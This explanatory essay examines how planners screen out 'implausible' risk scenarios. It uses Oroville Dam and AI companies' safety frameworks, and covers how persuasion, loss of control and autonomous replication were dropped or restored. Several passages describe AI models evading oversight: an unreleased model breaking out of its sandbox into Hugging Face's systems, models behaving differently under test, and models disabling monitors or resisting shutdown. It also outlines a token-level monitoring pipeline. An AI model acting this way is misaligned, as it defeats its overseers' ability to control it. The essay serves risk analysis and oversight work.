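# Plausibility filters in threat modeling and the risks they discard

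## What is a plausibility filter, and what does "plausible" mean?

A plausibility filter is a rule or habit by which planners drop scenarios they judge implausible before analysing them in detail. Dam engineers, biosafety regulators, civil emergency planners and AI companies all use such filters because people can imagine far more ways for things to go wrong than any staff has time to study. A filter may be an explicit numerical rule or little more than a shared sense in a meeting that something will not happen.

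Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest dam in the United States, went through a plausibility filter in 2014. Federal rules require an independent safety review of most large dams every five years, in which a team of state, federal and outside experts considers how the dam might fail. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, later found from public records that the Oroville team had declined to study 31 possible failures any further. One was the loss of the main spillway, a 3,000-foot concrete chute that carries surplus water away from the lake. Another was severe erosion of the bare hillside next to the chute, which serves as an emergency spillway. In both cases the team relied on the quality of the rock, which it called "very competent", meaning sound, lightly weathered and hard to erode.

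On 7 February 2017 a hole opened in the spillway chute at Oroville Dam, at less than a fifth of the flow the chute was designed for. The operators cut the releases, the lake rose, and on 11 February water ran down the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. Within 30 hours it had cut channels up to 50 feet deep into a slope that the owner and the regulator had expected to lose one to four feet of surface material. The flow peaked at about 12,500 cubic feet per second, on a hillside meant to take 350,000. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 180,000 people were ordered to evacuate. It also reports that construction records and photographs on file since the 1960s showed shear zones and erodible clay under the chute, which contradicted the claim that the rock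 was "very competent".

### From list to protection

A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about, including its cause, the steps involved, and the result. In one threat model for Oroville, water leaving the lake erodes the ground under the structures that hold back the rest, until they give way and the valley floods. A scenario is one specific course of events within a threat model, such as the hillside eroding back to the weir at its top. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, defines a threat model similarly and credits the researcher Rohin Shah with a fuller version for AI. Shah's version combines an account of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) with an account of how that leads to existential catastrophe. A threat model that broad includes many scenarios, and a good reason to drop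 one of them is not necessarily a reason to drop the rest.

Planners usually list hazards, screen the list, analyse what is left, rank it, and pay for protection against whatever ranks high. The screen needs a cutoff, a level of probability, evidence or explanation below which planners drop a scenario. Australia's gene technology regulator (OGTR) works in roughly this order when it decides whether to license a genetically modified organism. Under its *Risk Analysis Framework* (2013), assessors first identify risks, then work out how serious the harm could be and how likely it is only for the substantive ones. They then decide whether the risk needs controls, choose the controls, and monitor the result. Because the careful estimate of likelihood comes after the screen, any judgment of likelihood made during screening is a rough first impression.

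Some regulators try to keep that impression out of at least the listing step. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2020), which oversees Oroville and most other large American hydropower dams, tells review teams to ignore likelihood while they list failure modes and to follow each one through to failure, even if it looks very remote. This guards against a different fault, which is leaving a scenario off the list. The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 to cover such gaps with a category called "other". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) reply in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that acknowledging unknown scenarios does not stop them from surprising people. The Oroville team did not have this kind of gap, since both spillway failures were on its list.

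Once a scenario has failed the screen, nobody calculates its consequences, ranks it or buys instruments to watch for it, so it never reaches the steps that might have exposed the mistake. At Oroville, the next review did not expose it either. Hendron and colleagues found that consultants had treated parts of the five-yearly reports as updates of earlier ones, and had repeated the favourable description of the rock without checking the geological map that contradicted it. The owner classed repairs to the cracked chute as maintenance, so nobody critically reviewed the repair reports. Engineers measured the water leaking into the drains under the chute in 1969 and only sporadically afterwards. Much of this neglect began before the decisions of 2009 and 2014 to dismiss a chute failure, so the filter cannot have caused it, but those decisions gave people even less reason to look for problems.

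Years without a failure are weak evidence that a team was right to drop a risk. The chute had run only about ten times in 51 years. More generally, a failure with a one per cent chance each year has about a 95 per cent chance of not happening in the five years between two reviews, so a team that dropped it will usually have seen no failure by the next review.

The closure of Heathrow Airport in March 2025 is a milder, borderline case. A transformer fire cut off one of the airport's three independent electricity supply points. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, Heathrow's managers knew that such a loss would halt operations, and they had a plan to reconfigure the network in 10 to 12 hours. However, they did not think such a loss was likely and had not built a network that could switch over quickly. They had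 analysed the scenario and ranked it low rather than discarding it, so they at least had a plan when the fire happened.

### Two kinds of error

A wrong exclusion is dropping a scenario that was a real risk, and a false alarm is treating as a risk something that was not one. Neither depends on what happened next. Dropping a scenario with a one-in-twenty chance is a wrong exclusion even if the scenario never comes about, and a freak event does not prove that the people who ignored it judged badly. Oroville is an easy case because the Independent Forensic Team (2018), the outside engineers who investigated the incident, concluded that the failure of the chute, "although inevitable, was unexpected". If the failure was inevitable, the 2014 decision was wrong when the experts made it, and it would have been just as wrong if the winter of 2017 had been dry.

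With the same evidence, a lower cutoff discards fewer real risks but lets in more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. For example, anyone who had looked at the 1970 map of the chute's foundations would have had a strong reason to keep the chute failure on the list, but no new reason to keep most of the other candidates.

The two errors also differ in when their effects are felt. A false alarm immediately takes staff time and money from somebody's budget, while a wrong exclusion may cause harm decades later, to people who had no say in it. An organisation that learns only from the mistakes it notices will probably tighten its filter over time, since nearly all of those mistakes are false alarms.

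### Five tests that share a word

When a planner calls a scenario implausible, the remark may rest on any of five different tests. Planners rarely specify which.

**A causal pathway can be stated.** Under this pathway test, a risk is plausible if someone can give a causal chain from the hazard to the harm. The *Generic risk assessment framework for organisms* (2021) describes the standard form, a chain of events leading from a risk source (the organism) to harm to people or the environment. OpenAI uses plausibility in roughly this sense as one of its five criteria for choosing which AI risks to track. The test doesn't consider probability, so a meteorite hitting a reactor passes easily. Both spillway failures at Oroville also passed. Scenarios fail the test when nobody can yet explain how they would lead to harm.

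Third World Network, a campaign group, objects to the test in the case of gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through wild populations. It argues that assessors who choose the pathways also choose which risks to ignore, and end up looking for proof of harm. The objection is stronger when assessors demand a more complete chain. At Oroville, experts still disagreed about the chain after the event. The Independent Forensic Team thought that water forced through cracks and joints had lifted the slab. Hendron and colleagues thought it at least as plausible that decades of slow erosion had first hollowed out the ground, so that a piece of slab sagged and left an edge for the current to catch. Almost no one would have passed a filter that required the correct mechanism in advance. Requiring one coherent mechanism is much less demanding, and the 2014 team had met that requirement.

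**The probability exceeds a floor.** The cutoff in this sense is a number, though people often leave it unstated. The legal scholar Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, collected twelve meanings of the word from writing about legal evidence. Some require only a probability above zero, some a probability clearly above zero but under one half, and some a probability over one half. Dahlman admits he doesn't know whether he uses the word to mean 10–25 per cent, about 50, or 75–90. Disaster planners work with far smaller numbers. Oroville's designers expected the emergency spillway to be used about once in 800 years, roughly a 6 per cent chance over 50 years, and reviewers repeatedly dismissed the possibility of its failure because they expected it to be used so rarely. Hendron and colleagues respond that a very unlikely event is not necessarily a low risk, because risk also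 includes the consequences.

**The supporting evidence is good enough.** An estimate can be low because good evidence supports it or because nobody has looked. Dahlman treats this as a matter of robustness, meaning how likely it is that further evidence would change the assessment. In court, the worry is usually that a hypothesis will collapse under more investigation, but in a screening meeting the more dangerous possibility is that another week's work would lift a dismissed scenario over the cutoff. Much depends on whether a team requires good evidence for keeping a scenario, as some proposals to grade AI risks by the quality of evidence would do, or for dropping one. The Oroville team believed it had good evidence for dropping a scenario, but had not checked that evidence against the construction records.

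**The story fits what the person judging it already knows.** The psychologists Connell and Keane, whom Derbyshire and colleagues quote, call a scenario plausible if it is consistent with what is known to have happened before. Plausibility in this sense can differ from probability. Dahlman discusses an imaginary murder on a small island. The suspect has a medical condition that makes him an unlikely killer, but a thorough investigation shows that nobody else had the opportunity. The legal theorist Hylke Jellema calls the man's guilt highly probable but still an implausible explanation. Dahlman argues that Jellema is using "plausible" for the first impression, formed before the evidence came in, while the theorist Jellema was criticising meant something else by it.

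**A risk can be called plausible if a reasonable person would foresee it.** Lawyers use this standard in negligence cases, generally after the harm, to decide whether someone should have taken precautions. The reasonable person is an imaginary careful person in the planner's position, so the answer depends on how much that person would have read. J. David Rogers, a geological engineer who visited Oroville after the crisis, told KQED that the review panel had no "easy means" of seeing how bad the rock was, since the bedrock visible at the top of the chute looked sound. A reasonable person who only inspected the site might well have foreseen nothing, but one who had also read the construction geology would have known about the clay.

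### Likelihood and knowledge

Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, observed that futures researchers treat plausibility as a necessary condition for a useful scenario but don't agree on what it means. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews the existing definitions, most of which treat plausibility as a way of expressing uncertainty. It concludes that plausibility combines a judgement of how likely something is with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind that estimate is. It recommends stating both openly, with the likelihood given as an imprecise probability (a range such as 1 to 5 per cent) and the strength of knowledge judged separately. Glette-Iversen (2024), in *Contributions to Risk Analysis*, acknowledges that many users like the word because it lets them avoid committing to either, but holds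 that careful use requires some precision on both.

Anyone running a filter can separate "implausible" scenarios into those that evidence shows are unlikely and those that are only guessed to be. Suppose a team puts the probability of two scenarios at one in 10,000 a year. The first is an airliner crashing into a particular chemical works, and the estimate is unlikely to change much because it comes from decades of flight records. The second is a failure in a kind of plant that nobody has run before. That estimate is a guess, and a month of study might raise or lower it a hundredfold. The filter would discard both as implausible, though only the airliner scenario has been properly assessed.

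On the same account, plausible falls between possible and probable. An event is possible if nothing rules it out, and probable, in the everyday sense, if it is more likely than not. Plausible covers much of the range between them, where the likelihood is not negligible and there is some reason behind the estimate. Two rival explanations can both be plausible at 30 per cent each, but they cannot both be probable. Scholars still disagree about whether plausibility can be reduced to probability. The evidence theorists Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo say it cannot. Dahlman says all twelve of his meanings can, and he also expresses weak knowledge as the probability that new evidence would change the first estimate. A planner need not take sides, because both views require some account of how weak the knowledge is.

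In practice, people may not distinguish much between "plausible" and "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues gave 264 people with university degrees a diagram of the forces behind Covid-19 deaths in England or British house prices. They asked each person for a high and a low future value, which had to be "probable" for some participants, "plausible" for others and "surprising" for the rest. The "surprising" group gave clearly wider ranges. The "plausible" and "probable" ranges did not differ significantly for Covid-19 deaths and differed only slightly for house prices. The participants were not specialists, and they were setting extremes rather than screening a list, so the result does not transfer directly to a safety review. But it suggests that reviewers who are asked whether something is plausible may instead judge whether it is probable.

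*When to dismiss an alternative hypothesis or theory?* (Aven, 2023) applies the same concepts to cases where an official view exists and people are under pressure to dismiss alternatives. Aven proposes a checklist of aspects to consider before dismissing an alternative.

### One scenario under all five

A hypothetical harbour city has storm gates that close against high seas. A single cable under the roadway of a tunnel powers them. In one scenario, a lorry fire in the tunnel burns through the cable during a storm surge, so the gates stay open and the lower town floods. The flood committee's cutoff is a probability of one in 1,000 a year. Its records suggest that a fire hot enough to destroy the cable happens once in 50 years, and that surges require the gates on two days a year. If fires and surges are independent, the scenario's yearly probability is 1/50 × 2/365, or about one in 9,000.

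| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A causal pathway can be stated | Keep | Each step from fire to flood follows from the engineering drawings |
| Probability exceeds a floor | Drop | One in 9,000 is well under one in 1,000 |
| Evidence is good enough | Drop | Nobody has tested the cable in a fire, and there is no earlier case |
| Fits what the judge knows | Drop | The gates have closed at every surge the committee remembers |
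| A reasonable person would foresee it | Keep | An engineer who saw the only cable under a road would think of fire |

Two of the three verdicts to drop could change even if nothing about the harbour did. If the committee required good evidence for dropping a scenario, the untested cable would become a reason to keep it. If a tunnel firefighter sat on the committee, the story would fit a member's experience.

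The probability is also sensitive to storm-day traffic. High winds close the city's bridge, and fuel lorries that normally cross it then take the tunnel. If that makes a fire ten times as likely on surge days, the yearly probability rises to about one in 900, which is above the cutoff. If the committee followed Glette-Iversen and colleagues, it would record a range from one in 9,000 to one in 900 and note that its knowledge of storm-day traffic is weak. Counting lorries on a few stormy days would narrow the range.

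## How do AI companies and governments choose which threats to consider?

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the company will test its models for and the steps it will take if a test finds one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve of these frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Each list includes only the dangers that passed a plausibility filter. These dangers get tests and thresholds, and they can hold up a release. How the company handles any other danger depends on its other policies.

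### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains its filter more fully than most. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the closest attention goes to "Tracked Categories", areas of capability that the company measures before each major release and prepares safeguards for. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
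- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.
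- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI considers a threat plausible if it can identify a pathway to the harm. It doesn't require a precedent, and a footnote adds that harms that have never happened may still need significant safeguards. A few pages later, "plausible" refers to a minimum probability instead. The framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, but OpenAI doesn't give a number for that chance.

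Whether a danger can be measured depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger itself. If nobody has worked out how to test for a harm, it stays off the tracked list, however likely it is. One practical reason is that OpenAI's safeguards take effect when a model crosses a threshold, so the company must be able to tell when that happens.

The remaining criteria set priorities. A fraud that people could already commit in 2021 may not count as net new, even if it is certain to happen. A likely and enormous harm can also be excluded because it builds up over ten years. So a risk can be left off the tracked list even if everyone at OpenAI agrees that it is plausible.

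Because a risk must pass all five of OpenAI's criteria, the losses can add up. Suppose each criterion lets through four out of five real dangers. If the criteria are independent, the share that passes all of them is 0.8⁵, or about a third. The share could be as high as four-fifths, if every criterion excludes the same dangers, or as low as zero, if each excludes a different fifth. The criteria overlap a good deal, which reduces the losses. A danger with no known pathway will fail on plausibility and also on severity, because the severity criterion requires a plausible threat model. It will probably fail on measurability too, because it is hard to design a test for an unknown mechanism.

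OpenAI also leaves itself room for judgement. It calls the process a "holistic risk assessment" and draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. For example, it tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research. OpenAI describes the risk as a rapid acceleration in capabilities that is hard to track and could have severely harmful consequences that are hard to predict. This description doesn't explain how the acceleration would lead to harm. There are good reasons to track the risk anyway, but a strict reader of the five criteria could have excluded it.

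### What moved in 2025

The December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. The 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI says that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails.

The mention of severe harm suggests that persuasion failed the severity criterion. But a manipulated election that led to mass violence could kill thousands, so this explanation also requires judging every such threat model implausible, and OpenAI doesn't state that judgement. Persuasion might also fail to be net new, since governments and political parties ran influence campaigns long before 2021, although the criterion also counts an existing outcome as new if it becomes much cheaper to achieve. Measurability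 seems a less likely reason, because the earlier framework relied on evaluations in each of its tracked categories. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is probably the best explanation, because public opinion tends to shift slowly and a society can sometimes shift it back.

Another reason OpenAI gives, which is not among its five criteria, is that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This may well be true, but who can fix a problem has no bearing on whether the problem is real.

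OpenAI still works on persuasion, but no score on a persuasion test can now delay a model's release under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to hold back a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and persuasion is no longer a tracked category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns the risk to OpenAI's Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), to restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigations of influence operations.

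OpenAI moved two other dangers to a new middle tier called "Research Categories". One is autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. It had been part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI says it moved this danger because the threat models for it are "not yet sufficiently mature". Here OpenAI applies the evidence test, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the danger on the list.

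The other is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI says that it cannot fully study their development because much of the expertise is classified. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which do make the harm less likely. OpenAI can reasonably spend less effort on the risk if the barrier is physical, but if the barrier is classification, somebody with the right clearance needs to do the work. OpenAI says that it will consult US national security officials.

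Making a threat a Research Category is much better than ignoring it, because OpenAI then commits to developing the threat models, improving the tests and periodically reviewing the latest findings. It also lists a possible response for each category. For long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, the response already has some effect, because a model that reaches High in any Tracked Category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself pursuing harmful ends. For autonomous replication, the listed response is to make it a Tracked Category. OpenAI made persuasion neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category.

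Fortune (2025) reported that the update split AI safety and security experts. Some praised the clearer risk categories and what they saw as a stronger emphasis on new threats such as autonomous replication. That praise is a little odd because autonomous replication had just lost its tracked status, although it was easier to overlook under its old name. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded" and that the framework covers only threats that someone has already named and can measure, but noted that other companies do some of the same things.

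The second complaint relates to a change between OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 versions. The 2023 version included a process for identifying unknown risks. The 2025 version relies on the holistic assessment and on a review of the categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". That review can add a new danger, but the danger must still meet the five criteria to be tracked, and an unknown risk by definition has no stated pathway and no test.

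### Meta's simulatable scenarios

OpenAI credits Meta as a partial source for its criteria. Meta (2025) had published four criteria that February, and they match OpenAI's except that measurability is not a separate requirement. Meta includes it in the definition of "plausible", which requires that it be possible to identify a causal pathway to the catastrophic outcome and to define one or more "simulatable" threat scenarios along it.

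A simulatable scenario is one evaluators can act out, at least in part, to see whether a model helps. For a large-scale scam, they could ask a model to pick targets, write messages and move money between test accounts. For a slow loss of public trust in news, it is hard to say what they would set up. Under OpenAI's framework, a danger with a clear pathway but no test is plausible but not measurable, and it can go on the framework's research list. Under Meta's wording, the same danger is not plausible. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, but an executive who later asks why the company dropped a risk is more likely to call for further research if told "we could not test it" than if told "it was implausible."

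Meta justified a strict filter by arguing that it should concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and not spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. In 2025, this filter kept cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control.

Meta's 2026 version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the four criteria almost unchanged but adds loss of control as a risk. To do this, Meta defines the outcomes as failures of the controls that people have today, rather than as the catastrophes that an uncontrolled AI system might cause, many of which it thinks "may not be reasonably foreseeable". One outcome is losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment, for instance because the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. The other is losing the ability to monitor a system in operation,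 because the system disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

Evaluators can run simulations to check whether a model can tell a test from real use, or whether it will tamper with a monitor if doing so helps with a task. No simulation yet covers the step from lost control to catastrophe. Meta assumes, in a footnote, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system ceased to perform as intended. Some readers will find that assumption too strong, but Meta states it openly, and without a similar assumption its own test would have excluded a danger that it evidently takes seriously. The same approach might work for persuasion. A company could track whether its models defeat an existing protection against mass manipulation, such as fake-account detection, without predicting the result of any election.

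Meta also acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet its criteria because they "unfold gradually" or can be partly remedied. It calls these harms serious but leaves them to other safety processes, much as OpenAI does with persuasion.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI found that persuasion did not fit its criteria. Five months later, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which it sets critical levels. Both companies were looking at much the same technology and research, so the disagreement must come mostly from the criteria and how people applied them.

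Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first policy of this type in September 2023 and has since changed the format. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes rules on the contents, redaction and outside review of risk reports. A company can use such a report to explain its reasoning about a threat, which reviewers can then challenge, whereas a bare list of categories gives only the result. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but pointed out that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worried that other developers would treat the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An outside reviewer can question a pathway that appears in the report, but needs a separate idea of what the report should include to notice a missing one.

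### Threats that the law puts back

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of Californian and European law. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The harmful manipulation category brings back persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework thirteen months earlier. The new definition includes influence operations, election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes.

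Nothing suggests that OpenAI had changed its mind about the five criteria. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Manipulation returned because the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. Companies that sign the Code use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must conduct an open-ended search for systemic risks that their models might create, and must also assess four specified risks regardless of what they find. OpenAI now lists the same four.

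The Code combines a fixed list of risks with an open search for others. The list stops a company from arguing its way out of considering an inconvenient risk, and the search can catch dangers that the list's drafters did not think of. The search is the weaker safeguard because the company carries it out and judges the results itself. OpenAI's document describes "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks but ends up with only the four compulsory categories. There may have been no others to find, or companies may tend to treat a compulsory minimum as the whole list.

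Including a threat does not guarantee much analysis of it either. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four kinds of risk, but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess the fourth, manipulation. It has set three tiers of capability for each of the others and none for manipulation. The tiers for loss of control are exploratory, except those related to self-improvement. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release will often work better against influence operations than testing before release. This is reasonable, since a propaganda campaign depends on accounts and audiences that laboratory tests don't include.

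| Document | Manipulation | Loss of control | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Left to other policies | Self-improvement tracked; autonomous replication under research | Under research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Listed, with no tiers yet | Listed, with mostly exploratory tiers | Listed, with threat models still in development |
| Meta, first framework, 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
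| Meta, second framework, 2026 | Not listed | Listed as the failure of two controls | Not listed |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines the risks it covers as "foreseeable and material," and OpenAI uses the same phrase in its governance framework. Foreseeability here is close to the reasonable-person test in negligence cases. If a developer believes, as Meta does, that many harms from loss of control cannot reasonably be foreseen, it might conclude that the definition excludes them. OpenAI avoids this problem by naming loss of control as a category. It also counts certain acts by a model as loss of control regardless of their consequences, including conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

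The governance framework sets a much lower severity bar than OpenAI's own criteria in the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would therefore meet the governance framework's severity threshold but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's. However, the "single incident" condition makes slow harms harder to include, much as OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable does. A thousand small manipulations that together damaged a country would be hard to count as one incident.

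The British government handles slow harms separately from sudden events. For sudden events, its National Risk Register uses reasonable worst-case scenarios, each the worst version of a risk still considered plausible enough to plan for, and excludes anything below a minimum likelihood. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that it has to manage continuously, so it avoids the awkward task of estimating whether an AI catastrophe is likely enough to include. But this leaves planners with no single AI scenario to compare with a pandemic or a national power cut when money is short. The chronic category also fits some AI risks better than others. It suits a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, but an AI system that attacked a power grid would be a sudden event.

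### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had anticipated this kind of threat in its 2025 framework, under cybersecurity, one of the risk categories it tracked. It warned that a model with enough autonomy might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services," which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. (A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment for running untrusted software.)

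OpenAI was nevertheless not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments of frontier models and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The choice of which runs to monitor was therefore a second filter, applied after the framework. OpenAI had kept the threat model but excluded the scenario in which this model would carry it out in this test. On Pachocki's account, that exclusion was a mistake, and improving the five criteria would not have prevented it.

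OpenAI's new monitoring system shows the resources needed to watch for a wider range of threats. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a small chunk of text). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Before the breach, it would have been hard to justify using that much computing power to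 monitor runs that nobody thought dangerous.

In the same weeks, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of its two levels. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it paused many Astra workloads until they could meet stricter security rules. This follows a practice described in the governance framework, where OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI thus treats uncertainty as a reason for caution once it tracks a danger, yet it removed autonomous replication from the tracked list because the threat models for it were immature. The decision about whether to track a danger therefore matters more than it seems to, because OpenAI applies this caution only to the dangers it tracks.

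In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra might already have reached that level when the company announced a revision on 18 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the revision as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what future models can do, but it did not mention the criteria for choosing threats. Three months later, OpenAI was still assessing its models in the same three tracked categories, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

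## When does screening out unlikely scenarios help?

The simplest argument for a filter is that it saves time and money. British officials defend their cutoff for civil emergencies partly by citing limited capacity. A filter can also stop planners from focusing on scenarios just because they are vivid, or from taking precautions that do more harm than good.

### Movie plots

The American security expert Bruce Schneier has long criticised governments for planning against what he calls movie-plot threats. In New Internationalist he defines one as "an overly specific attack scenario", such as terrorists with crop dusters. Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, argues roughly as follows:

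1. A detailed story frightens people more than a general danger does, so politicians and officials spend money on it.
2. A defence built for one story works only if the planners guessed the story correctly. If a country spends billions on its subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money.
3. Terrorists can choose another target. Guarding the subways makes commuting safer, but the country as a whole may be no safer.
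4. A large country has too many trains, stadiums, schools and markets to guard them all.
5. Governments should therefore put more money into measures that work whatever the plot is, such as intelligence, investigation and emergency response.

Suppose terrorists are planning one attack and have 200 equally attractive targets. Guarding one target perfectly gives at most a one-in-200 chance of stopping the attack, and no chance if the terrorists notice the guards and choose another. A good ambulance service saves lives whichever target they attack.

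After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Schneier's *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"* pointed out that they had required only men with guns and grenades. One case doesn't prove much, and the hijackings of September 2001 would have sounded like a movie plot a month earlier. But investigators can sometimes catch plotters without predicting the plot, so Schneier's proposal doesn't require anyone to know which outlandish plots are real.

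The argument is weaker for accidents. Accidents do not adapt to defences, so a defence against one specific failure, such as a reinforced spillway, keeps its value. Dropping a specific scenario is also safer if a general measure still covers it. At Oroville, for example, evacuation protected people from a failure that the experts had dismissed.

Schneier also explains why officials hold on to movie plots. They know people will judge them in hindsight. If terrorists attack a chemical plant, people will ask why nobody protected chemical plants. This pressure works against organisations' tendency to tighten their filters over time, but it mostly favours scenarios that resemble the last disaster.

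### The risks of precautions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against any possible serious harm even when the evidence is weak. Sunstein (2003) argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all". For example, a new drug might injure patients, so a regulator following the principle should ban it. But a ban might kill patients who need the drug, so the regulator should also not ban it. Waiting for more evidence leaves some patients untreated. Every option carries a risk, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently could not choose any of them.

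People still feel that the principle guides them. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, believe that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They may also pay little attention to how likely a harm is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites experiments with electric shocks and arsenic as evidence that when a risk arouses strong emotions, large differences in its probability barely change how much people worry. A numerical cutoff partly remedies this, because planners have to estimate a risk's probability before they can apply the cutoff.

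However, Sunstein does not recommend ignoring unlikely disasters. *Paralyzing Principle* accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster", and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (Sunstein, 2007) warns against both panic and "utter neglect". His objection also applies more to action than to analysis, because banning a drug can kill people, while keeping a scenario on a list for another month of study usually only takes time.

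### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting in Afghanistan between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's response in the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". Suskind says this standard shaped the administration's actions for years and separated analysis from action.

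A cutoff of 1 per cent is not too low for a nuclear attack. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1 per cent chance of an attack means an expected loss of 1,000 lives. ABC News' *Who's Counting* points out that even a smaller probability can sometimes justify action. But it is a mistake to ignore the probability once a threat has passed the cutoff. Suppose a military response would prevent the attack but kill 5,000 people. If the attack were certain, the response would save 95,000 lives on balance. If the chance of attack were 1 per cent, the response would kill 5,000 people to prevent 1,000 expected deaths.

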